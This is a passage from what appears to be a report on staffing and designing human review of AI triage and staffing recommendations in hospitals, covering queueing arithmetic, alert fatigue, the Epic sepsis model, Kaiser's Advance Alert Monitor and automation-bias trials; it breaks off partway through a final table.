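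Interruptions have a similar effect. If phone calls and questions take 12 minutes of every hour, each review effectively takes 7.5 minutes. Utilisation at the 60% trigger rate rises to 75%, and the average wait goes from 9 minutes to about 22. At the 90% trigger rate she gets nine cases an hour, finishes eight, and falls further behind all day. A single long interruption may be worse for the patients whose cases arrive during it. If she spends 40 minutes at a cardiac arrest, four new cases will typically arrive at the 60% trigger rate, and one that came just after she left waits the full 40 minutes.

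### Setting a time limit

The time limit for a review should depend on how soon a patient could come to harm. If a patient with chest pain could come to harm 30 minutes after the trigger, and the review takes 6 minutes and starting treatment takes 14, the review must begin within 10 minutes. The clock has to start when the trigger fires, because starting it when the reviewer opens the case would leave the wait out of the record.

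Although the average wait of 9 minutes is within that limit, 31% of cases would miss it. To reduce this to about 5%, reviews must take up no more than about 20% of the nurse's time, or two reviews an hour. She can do other work the rest of the time, provided she can drop it immediately. Two reviewers who share one queue can handle about nine reviews an hour within the same limit, more than four times as many as one reviewer, because they are seldom both busy at once.

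A cautious safe default allows a longer limit, but only while monitored bays are free. By Little's law, an average of 1.5 patients are waiting for or undergoing review at the 60% trigger rate, and nine at the 90% rate. Few departments have nine monitored bays to spare.

The hospital can also put a second reviewer on call. In the 90% example, if she joins whenever three cases are waiting and leaves once the queue is shorter, the average wait falls from 54 minutes to between six and seven, and she spends about nine minutes an hour on reviews. This assumes she can start at once, so a colleague who needs 20 minutes to arrive would help much less.

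### When putting urgent cases first helps

If some cases can't wait, the reviewer can take them first. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for a radiologist who finishes the scan in hand and then takes the most urgent one waiting. With two classes of case and the same average review time for both, they reduce to

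urgent wait = ρS/(1 − u), and other wait = ρS/((1 − u)(1 − ρ)),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that urgent cases take up. If three of the nine cases an hour are urgent, they wait about 8 minutes and the others wait 77. The average over all nine is still 54, since changing the order creates no extra time. If the reviewer breaks off whatever she is doing for an urgent case, its wait falls to under 3 minutes.

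When software moves some patients up the queue, others wait longer, and which patients wait longer depends on the conditions it flags. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated one radiologist reading brain scans at 30 minutes each, with software flagging blocked large arteries and subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. Patients with those conditions waited less. Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, another dangerous bleed, waited much longer because no software flagged it. False alarms add to such delays. In a simpler simulation, where the software flagged only blocked arteries, making it flag more scans helped at first. Then false alarms filled the front of the queue, the benefit shrank, and the average delay for patients with a subdural bleed grew from under 15 minutes to about 50. These results come from simulations, and the researchers had no clinical data on a department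 using several such tools.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest scans taken at one American academic hospital before and after it installed software to flag pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The table gives the average time from scan to first report for patients who had a clot.

| | Before | After | Saving | Saving predicted by a queue model |
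|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8:00–17:00 | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (could be chance) | 2.1 min |

A new scan of any type arrived about every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. In the model, adding one radiologist in working hours cut the predicted time saved by reordering the queue almost to zero, because the scans with clots would have had a short wait anyway. A hospital that gets a large benefit from reordering its queue should therefore check whether it has enough reviewers.

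The match between prediction and observation is less impressive than it looks. The researchers didn't know how many radiologists were available at any moment. The department said three or four, and the predictions in the table assume three. The researchers also had to drop 5,327 of the 16,579 scans because staff had apparently entered a completion time later than the report. Most of the "after" period fell in the Covid-19 pandemic, when much else in the hospital changed. The general point that the saving depends on how busy the reviewers are still holds, because it follows from the arithmetic and not from this hospital's data.

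The study also had to estimate reading times from the gaps between finished cases, because the system recorded when a radiologist closed a scan but not when they opened it. A hospital planning its reviews should log both times.

### Raising thresholds at busy hours

A department can also shorten the queue by reviewing fewer cases when it is busy. In the earlier invented calibration table, 1,600 of 10,000 level 3 recommendations had a stated undertriage risk above 5%, and 400 had a risk above 20%. Suppose that on a busy evening the software makes 25 such recommendations an hour and interruptions stretch each review to 12 minutes. The average wait is then 48 minutes with a 5% threshold and 3 minutes with a 20% threshold.

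Raising the threshold would leave the 1,200 patients between the two thresholds without a review at the hours when a patient at the wrong level waits longest. Of those patients, 132 were undertriaged, and a reviewer who corrects four misses in five would have caught about 106 of them. A department that does this should leave its mandatory categories alone, write down in advance how far each threshold may rise, and record how many reviews it skipped.

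Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out when to raise the threshold. In their model, cases arrive at random, each with a risk score, and a controller either lets the software decide or sends the case to a queue for human experts. The model assigns a cost to each wrong automated decision, each review, and each minute a case waits. Because each new review delays those behind it, its true cost grows with the queue. This raises R in the cost-based threshold for triage. If a backlog makes one review as costly as three, the threshold for the patient with a cough rises from 6.3% to 18.8%.

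The model also allows the software's reliability to change. When reliability drops, the best threshold falls, because the same score now means a higher risk. So a department may have to review more cases when its reviewers are already behind. Wang and Rachev prove that beyond a certain combination of arrivals and unreliability, every threshold either lets too many unsafe decisions take effect or makes the queue grow for ever. At that point, the department needs more reviewers or has to stop relying on the software.

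These results are mathematical proofs rather than clinical findings, and two of their assumptions are optimistic. The first is that the controller always has accurate information about the software's current reliability, whereas a hospital may find out weeks later. The second is that each review has a fixed cost and the reviewer is never wrong. Programming the resulting thresholds into a live system would be odd, but the direction of each adjustment seems sound.

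*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) studies how to assign cases when the division of work is fixed, such as 90% to the software and 10% to a person. The best policy subtracts a penalty, called a "shadow price", from each person's or program's expected accuracy on a case, then gives the case to whichever has the highest result. The penalty is higher for those whose time is scarcer. With one person and one program, the person gets the 10% of cases where her advantage over the software is greatest.

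Their method learns these advantages as it runs and raises the penalty for anyone who has recently had more than their share. But the shares are long-run averages, so the nurse could still get five cases in ten minutes and none for the next hour. The method also treats all errors as equally bad and, in its main version, receives the right answer immediately after each decision. Wu and colleagues use radiology as an example, but they tested the method on general tasks involving tables, images and text, not in a working hospital.

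### Who reviews when nurses are scarce

Staffing triggers fire when a ward is short of nurses, and the obvious reviewer is often one of the nurses on shift. If a night shift has two registered nurses and the nurse in charge spends 20 minutes phoning other wards, the other nurse has to look after all the patients, but if the nurse in charge waits to call until the ward is calmer, the trigger has achieved nothing.

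The shortages also occur together. Suppose a hospital averages one staffing trigger an hour and a site manager takes 15 minutes to review each. Her utilisation is 25%, and the queue formula predicts an average wait of 5 minutes. But during a flu outbreak, six wards may trigger at the evening handover, and the last waits 75 minutes. The formula fails because it assumes that triggers arrive independently. The manager would do better to review all six wards together, since a nurse she sends to the first ward isn't available for the sixth.

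| Reviewer | Knowledge | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in charge | Knows the patients and staff, but only on one ward | Immediate, unless she is with a patient | Low, as the decision affects her own workload |
| Site manager | Sees every ward and can move staff, but doesn't know the patients | Minutes, or much longer when several wards call | Outside the ward, but under pressure over beds and budgets |
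| Remote nurse team | Sees the records, but not the patients or the ward | Minutes, if the team has enough staff | High |
| On-call physician | Can judge diagnosis and treatment, but may know little about rosters | Unpredictable, as she may be in theatre | Outside the nursing rota, but may have patients of her own waiting |

For staffing decisions, the site manager is usually the best reviewer, but should make a short call to the nurse in charge to learn what the figures leave out. The manager also needs to be able to offer help, such as sending a reserve nurse or stopping admissions. For triage decisions, a senior nurse in the department can see the patient, which nobody off site can do. The on-call physician is most useful as a second reviewer for cases that depend on a diagnosis.

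Charge nurses can use the software's output well when it helps with work they already do. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, notes that charge and bedside nurses in a Canadian study used risk information from the CHARTwatch system for monitoring and assigning patients.

### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

The best-documented remote team works for Kaiser Permanente, an American health care group, in northern California. Every hour, Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor calculates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. The team reviews patients' risk rather than a software recommendation, but the staffing problem is the same.

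*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that sends an alert when a patient's risk is 8% or more. This threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 350 ward patients would get about ten a day. At this threshold the system has a sensitivity of 49%, which means it misses about half of the deteriorations.

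In the two pilot hospitals, ward clinicians could see the scores on their screens. For the wider programme, Kaiser removed the scores from those screens and had specially trained nurses handle the alerts first. A remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse in the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The remote nurse then follows the case to check that staff keep to the programme's standards. The rapid-response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients, so an alert doesn't take a nurse away from a ward.

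Patients on a ward often deteriorate slowly, which leaves time for these extra steps. Kipnis, Turk and colleagues (2016) report in *Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score* that patients who need an unplanned move to intensive care show signs of deterioration 6 to 24 hours earlier. A patient with chest pain in a waiting room may not have that long, so a triage department that copied the remote team would need a much shorter time limit.

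Sharing the team between hospitals also makes it affordable. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, report about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or roughly two per hospital per day. If screening each alert took 30 minutes, one hospital would need about an hour of a nurse's time a day. All 21 hospitals together would need 22 hours a day, enough to justify two nurses at a time.

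Escobar and colleagues measured the effect while the programme was being introduced gradually in 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold after the programme had started at that hospital with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for age, illness, the general trend over time and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Fewer patients went to intensive care, and hospital stays were shorter.

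The researchers also checked whether the programme drew attention away from patients who never reached the threshold. These patients were no more likely to die than before, although they went home very slightly later.

The study can't show which part of the programme helped. Only the first three hospitals started in random order, and practical considerations decided the order of the rest. The researchers found no clear change in how often staff measured vital signs or in the treatments they gave, so they couldn't rule out a general improvement in the hospitals' culture. They cite a smaller randomised trial of automated alerts that found shorter stays but no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. The result is good evidence for the whole package of score, remote nurses, rapid-response nurses and training, but much weaker evidence for buying the score alone.

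All 21 hospitals adopted the programme, which Kaiser Permanente says won an International Hospital Federation award in 2021. The systematic review *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* includes another quality-improvement project on the programme, with 11,723 cases and controls. The review credits the programme with earlier management of high-risk patients and more uniform work by rapid-response teams, but its summary gives no new figure for deaths. Escobar and colleagues doubted that many hospitals could copy the arrangement, because few can spread the cost of a remote team over 21 sites.

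## Keeping reviewers responsive to alerts

Even reviewers who have time for every triggered recommendation may stop reading them properly if most turn out to be correct. The working party that developed the National Early Warning Score worried about this kind of alert fatigue. Adding reviewers shortens the wait but doesn't raise the share of alerts worth reading.

Most of the evidence comes from alerts about drugs, overdue tests and sepsis. Checking a triage level or a roster is a somewhat different task, so these studies are better evidence of how people react to alerts in general than of how often a particular reviewer will miss an error.

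### Overload and learned disregard

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why reviewers stop responding to alerts. One is overload, in which someone who gets many alerts during complicated work can't pick out the ones that matter. The other is learned disregard, in which someone who has repeatedly found an alert useless expects it to be useless again. If overload is the main cause, removing almost any alerts should help, but if learned disregard is, the remaining alerts also have to be right more often.

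*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) examined the records of 112 physicians and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

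Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (for example, 14% instead of 20%). About a quarter of reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year was not clearly associated with acceptance.

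The researchers treated repeated reminders as a form of overload, since clearing them takes attention. But repeats are equally consistent with learned disregard, because a clinician who has dismissed a reminder has little reason to expect anything new when it comes back. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats after overriding the first reminder, compared with 52% after accepting it.

There was less evidence that familiarity alone makes people less responsive to alerts. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their launch, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, which was for flu vaccination in older patients. Patients who come in late in the flu season have often had the vaccine elsewhere, which probably explains the decline.

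An earlier study, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), did find a decline among 178 physicians who received alerts about patients who might suit a clinical trial. They responded to about half of the alerts at first, and the rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. After 36 weeks it was still between 30% and 40%. (Ancker and colleagues describe the fall as weekly, but that would have brought the rate down to about 19% by then.) The physicians may have tired of the alerts or already referred most of the patients who were willing to join.

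Six reminders are too few to rule out a slow decline of this kind, especially among clinicians who were already getting thousands of alerts a year. The evidence for overload isn't conclusive either. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who differed in other ways, and those who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which overload alone would not explain. Still, a hospital has good reason to start by removing repeated alerts and alerts that arrive together, because this would help under either explanation.

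The pattern also appears in hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of nursing research, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off. A nurse who reviews triage recommendations may have been hearing such alarms all morning, so a department should count the alerts she receives from every system.

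The timing of an alert also affects how people respond to it. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders in the New York study appeared at that moment.

### Why a high override rate is not proof of fatigue

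Ancker and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding an alert is often the right decision, so these figures are not a measure of fatigue. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports a study of more than 157,000 alerts to 1,718 outpatient providers in the Boston area. The providers overrode 52% of the alerts, and the researchers judged 53% of those overrides appropriate. The providers therefore wrongly overrode about 24% of all alerts.

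In triggered review, a reviewer who accepts the software's recommendation is in effect overriding the trigger. If 14% of triggered recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer will accept the other 86%. But a reviewer who accepts 86% could also be changing some correct recommendations and accepting some wrong ones.

The rate also depends on how often the software repeats an alert. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes the redesign of one advisory in a patient record system. After the redesign, the advisory fired 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12, but staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after. Clicks per alert therefore fell from about 0.60 to 0.14, which on its own would wrongly suggest a collapse in attention.

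A better measure is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. To get it, a second experienced nurse has to judge a sample of triggered cases without knowing what the reviewer decided. The hospital can then compare reviews early in a shift with those that came after 20 other alerts. If reviewers correct a smaller share later on, and the cases are equally difficult, fatigue is a likely cause. (Tiredness from the shift itself is another, so it helps to compare busy and quiet shifts as well.)

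### What a stricter trigger gains and loses

Suppose a department's software makes 240 recommendations a day and 2% of them are wrong. The next table compares two hypothetical triggers for human review. The broad trigger sends reviewers 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones. The strict trigger sends them 70% of the wrong recommendations and 4% of the correct ones.

| Per day | Broad trigger | Strict trigger |
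|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Wrong ones sent to a reviewer | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct ones sent to a reviewer | 23.5 | 9.4 |
| Total reviews | 27 | 13 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 26% |
| Share of wrong ones the reviewer corrects | 60% | 85% |
| Errors corrected | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The positive predictive value is low because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. Even if the trigger flags only a small share of the correct ones, these false alarms outnumber the errors it catches.

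Reviewers see fewer errors under the strict trigger but make more corrections, a result that depends entirely on the assumed change in attention. If they still corrected only 60% of the errors they saw, the strict trigger would yield 2.0 corrections a day, fewer than the broad one. It yields more only if they correct over 69%. The studies of reminders give some reason to expect an improvement, but they measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, and none shows that halving the number of reviews would raise a reviewer's correction rate from 60% to 85%.

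A department can find out by trying each trigger and having the second nurse judge every triggered case. It would need about 50 wrong recommendations under each trigger, or roughly two weeks of each, to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 60% versus 85%. A smaller difference would take much longer.

More accurate software makes it harder to keep reviewers responsive. If an update halves the error rate to 1% and the broad trigger otherwise works as before, the trigger's positive predictive value drops to 7.5%. Reviewers then find one error in every 13 flagged cases instead of one in seven. Patients are safer overall, but the reviewer's job is more monotonous, so the hospital should reconsider the trigger's threshold.

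### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known case of a prediction model that produced many alerts and little benefit. More than half of American hospitals use the patient record system made by the US company Epic, and hundreds of them adopted the model. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes a test of the model on 2018 and 2019 records from the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays. With an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. In 100 typical stays, it would flag 18 patients, about two of whom had sepsis, and miss five others who had it.

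Even when an alert was correct, clinicians were often already treating the patient. Of 6,971 flagged stays, only 183 involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look into 38 alerts to find one such patient.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to clinicians. The number of alerts can also change even if the threshold stays the same. When Covid-19 arrived, sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals jumped even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

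In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

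The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily get far too many alerts or miss most cases.

The figures look worse when researchers count each alert separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint about three Boston-area hospitals, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of counting, using the general version of the model without local training. They found that 14.5% of positives were correct when counted by hospital stay, or about six false alarms for each true one, compared with 4%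 when counted by prediction, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

The difference arises because the count by stay relies on hindsight. It uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and excludes any false alarms earlier in that patient's stay. A hospital that asks a vendor for a positive predictive value should therefore also ask what the vendor counted as one alert.

### Six ways to reduce the burden

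Each of the usual remedies can also hide a patient who is in danger.

| Remedy | Intended effect | How it can hide a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Severity tiers | Only the gravest alerts interrupt work | The software puts a grave case in a low tier |
| Non-interrupting notices | The reviewer reads them when she has time | She never reads them |
| Removing duplicates | Each alert appears once | The only person who saw it didn't act |
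| Quiet period after a review | No new alert for a few hours | The patient gets worse in that time |
| Required reasons | Nobody dismisses an alert without thinking | The reviewer picks whichever answer is quickest |
| Learned suppression | Software hides alerts that people usually dismiss | It learns from people who were too tired to read them |

AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses *severity tiers*. The software checks the clinician's work, the reverse of a nurse checking a triage recommendation. A language model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and returns a colour. Green means the model found no problem, and yellow means a lesser concern that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician has to look at it before going on but still makes the decision.

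In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in a study of AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model. In a sample of visits that independent physicians rated, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These results from real clinics are encouraging, but OpenAI had an interest in them, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the alert colours from that of the advice.

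Alert tiers are only as reliable as the judgement used to assign them. A model that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will probably also give that recommendation a yellow alert, which doesn't interrupt the reviewer. For triage and staffing, a hospital can avoid this by deciding in advance which recommendations would do the most harm if wrong, and having those interrupt the reviewer whatever colour the model would choose.

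*Non-interrupting notices* include scores on a dashboard and lists of patients whose risk is above a threshold. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review, notes that these interrupt less than pop-ups but are easier to miss. Its example is a ranked list that helps hospital pharmacists decide which patients to see first. A list works well for people who already plan their day around one, as a site manager might when reviewing doubtful rosters for next week. It is a poor choice for chest pain, unless an item left unopened for a few minutes triggers an interrupting alert.

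The New York data are the best argument for removing duplicate alerts, but they also show the limits of doing so. Once clinicians had overridden a drug warning, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats, so removing those would have changed almost nothing they did. But clinicians who had accepted a reminder also accepted 48% of its repeats, perhaps because some tests fall due several times a year. A safe rule would remove an alert only if the same person has already dismissed it and the patient's data haven't changed. After a handover, the incoming nurse should see any alert the previous nurse dismissed.

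Removing irrelevant alerts may change reviewers' behaviour only modestly. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before irrelevant ones were removed and 86% afterwards.

A *quiet period*, which silences a model for a set time after each alert, reduces the number of alerts but can also block correct ones. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour quiet period for the sepsis model, the total number of alerts fell substantially, but the alerts were no more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that this also made the model worse at telling patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, and the quiet period then blocked the alert that would have come at the right time.

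That calculation may exaggerate the harm, because an early alert counts as false even if it leads a nurse to watch the patient more closely. Both simulations also started the quiet period when the alert fired, whether or not anyone had read it. A hospital should start the quiet period only when a reviewer has finished, and end it early if the patient's condition changes.

For example, suppose a senior nurse reviews a woman with abdominal pain at 13:00 and accepts level 3, and the trigger then stays quiet for four hours. At 14:30 the woman's pulse has gone from 88 to 118, and the software's probability that she needs a more urgent level has risen from 22% to 45%. Under a fixed quiet period nobody hears about it until 17:00. If any doubling of the probability ends the quiet period, the nurse gets a new alert at once. (All of these figures are invented.)

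*Required reasons* don't reduce the number of alerts, and it isn't clear that they improve decisions. Their effect depends largely on which choice needs a reason. If the nurse must type a sentence to change the software's recommendation but can accept it with one click, a tired nurse will tend to accept it without checking, which the review should prevent. It would be safer to require a brief reason for either choice in high-harm cases and no reason in other cases.

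*Learned suppression* uses a second model to predict which alerts people will find useful and hides the others. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cite one study in which tailoring kidney-related alerts to the patient's circumstances was associated with fewer inappropriate overrides. But they note that most studies of AI-based decision support were done at single sites. Suppression can also hide useful information. In one simulation of the auditor models for emergency care, an auditor hid nearly all the useful predictions of a very accurate model.

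If reviewers ignored alerts about confused elderly patients on busy nights, a model trained on their responses may learn to hide such alerts. Nobody can respond to a hidden alert, so the records will not show the mistake. A hospital that uses such a model should train it on cases where somebody has established whether the recommendation was wrong. It should also show reviewers a random sample of the alerts that the model would have hidden, and exempt the mandatory categories from filtering.

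### Setting a threshold by alerts per shift

A hospital can also design its alerts around the number its staff can handle. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (Li, Iscoe and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in ADAPT, a trial in the emergency departments of an American health system. The software looks for patients with opioid use disorder who could start buprenorphine, a medicine that reduces illicit opioid use and deaths. A model scores patients' records every night so that its flag is ready when a patient arrives.

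The researchers considered how many alerts to expect per shift at each site and chose a threshold that would make most alerts worth an interruption. Since a high threshold misses people, they added simple rules to help catch them. An alert also fires if the patient's complaint suggests opioid use, if an ambulance crew has given the overdose-reversal drug naloxone, or if a nurse has recorded a withdrawal score above 7. No alert fires for patients who are pregnant, who have opted out of research, or who already have a prescription for treatment.

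Physicians then checked the records of 217 patients without knowing what the model had predicted. Of the 103 patients it had flagged, 92 had the disorder, a positive predictive value of 89%. That is far above anything the sepsis studies found, but the trade-off is that the model misses many patients. Li and colleagues estimate that it finds only 40% of those with the disorder. The true figure could be anywhere from 24% to 64%, because the estimate depends on just five missed patients among the 114 unflagged ones. The estimate also covers the model alone, and Li and colleagues did not report how many of the missed patients the simple rules would find.

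In a test on old records, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the positive predictive value from 85% to 95% but reduced sensitivity from 89% to 55%. The test used a count of diagnosis codes as its reference instead of a physician's judgement, so the exact values are less reliable than the general trade-off.

The expected load is about 77 flags a day across three departments, or roughly nine per department in an eight-hour shift. This estimate needs caution because it is based on a yearly total of 866,569 encounters, which would mean almost 800 patients a day in each department. That is implausibly many, so the total may include other sites. The number of alerts that staff see will also differ, because the simple rules add some and the exclusions remove others. The trial's results are not yet available, so it is not known whether the alerts help patients. In an earlier trial by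 the same group, a decision tool for starting buprenorphine did not increase the number of patients who received it.

Finding 40% of patients may be acceptable when those the software misses get ordinary care and can start treatment on another visit, but it would be indefensible for heart attacks. A triage department can still start from the number of reviews its staff can do per shift, provided it counts the mandatory ones first. If a senior nurse can review 12 cases properly in a shift and five are mandatory, the confidence trigger can add seven more. If 15 are mandatory, raising the confidence threshold won't help, and the department needs another reviewer.

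## Making the review a real check

A reviewer can open every triggered case on time and still correct no errors. The senior nurse who reviewed the man with the cough found his new confusion by talking to him and his daughter, and she could easily have missed it. Automation bias might have led her to accept the "alert" and "level 3" on her screen. She might have had only 40 seconds because five other cases were waiting, or she might have reviewed him from an office upstairs, using a record that didn't mention confusion. Or she might have noticed it but had no authority to move him ahead of other patients. The log entry would be "reviewed, accepted", the same as for a correct recommendation.

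A hospital has to find out which of these problems it has, because the remedies differ. A better screen may reduce automation bias, but it won't help a nurse who has no monitored bay to offer.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free advice, while the other got advice in which the researchers had deliberately inserted serious errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

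Patel, who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the errors were in three of the six cases and that average accuracy was 73.3% with the flawed advice and 84.9% with the error-free advice. (He calls this a 14-point reduction. The two averages differ by 11.6 points, so the 14 may be an adjusted figure.)

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and can't show how the physicians would have done alone. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little here that GPT-4o is an old model. The physicians knew about AI's weaknesses and were free to ignore the advice, but the errors still lowered their scores.

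### An experiment with withheld predictions

If wrong advice does harm, one remedy is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians in nine American states, nearly all working in hospital medicine. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of them. Clinicians rated how likely each condition was and decided whether to give the standard treatment for it. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

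Each clinician did nine cases, the first three without software. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the software's predictions and 134 to see them with the doubtful ones replaced by the message "the model defers to you." Three of those six cases contained at least one prediction that the software usually got wrong.

The next table covers only the conditions for which it usually got the prediction wrong, 28 of the 135.

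| | No software | All predictions shown | Doubtful ones withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Condition absent, but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Condition present, but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition absent, but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Condition present, but not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to treat more conditions that patients didn't have and miss more conditions they did have. Withholding those predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level but left missed treatment almost unchanged. The study's full title says that selective prediction increases false negatives, which is true compared with having no software (42% against 31%) but not compared with showing the wrong predictions.

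The software also helped where it was right. For the other 107 predictions, correct treatment decisions rose from 76% without software to 81% when all predictions were shown and 83% when doubtful ones were withheld. Weighting both sets by size gives overall rates of very roughly 73% without software, 75% with all predictions shown and 77% with the doubtful ones withheld.

There are several reasons for caution. Withholding predictions restored almost all of the lost diagnostic accuracy, the outcome the researchers had registered in advance, and the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. They compared each version of the software with no software, but did not compare the two versions with each other. The cases without software always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold,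 adding a few correct ones to make the selection imperfect. A real confidence trigger would let some wrong predictions through, so it would probably prevent less harm.

### Wording a "low confidence" notice

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. For example, the software might give pneumonia a score of 85 and defer on heart failure for a patient who has both. A clinician who prescribes antibiotics may feel she has found the cause and stop looking.

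Explaining the notice didn't prevent this. Clinicians in the withholding group had to confirm that when the software deferred, it might or might not have predicted the condition. They also had to rate all three conditions, including any that the software had left blank. Among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without software to 43% with withholding. Among clinicians who had used them, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study wasn't designed to compare these groups.

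The result also casts doubt on simulations, such as Brown and colleagues' test of auditor models, that assume clinicians decide the same way when a prediction is hidden as when there is no software. Clinicians who know that a prediction has been hidden may decide differently.

For triage, a notice should state which urgent possibility remains open and what the nurse should do about it.

| Notice | What a busy nurse may conclude |
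|---|---|
| "Level 3, low confidence" | Probably level 3 |
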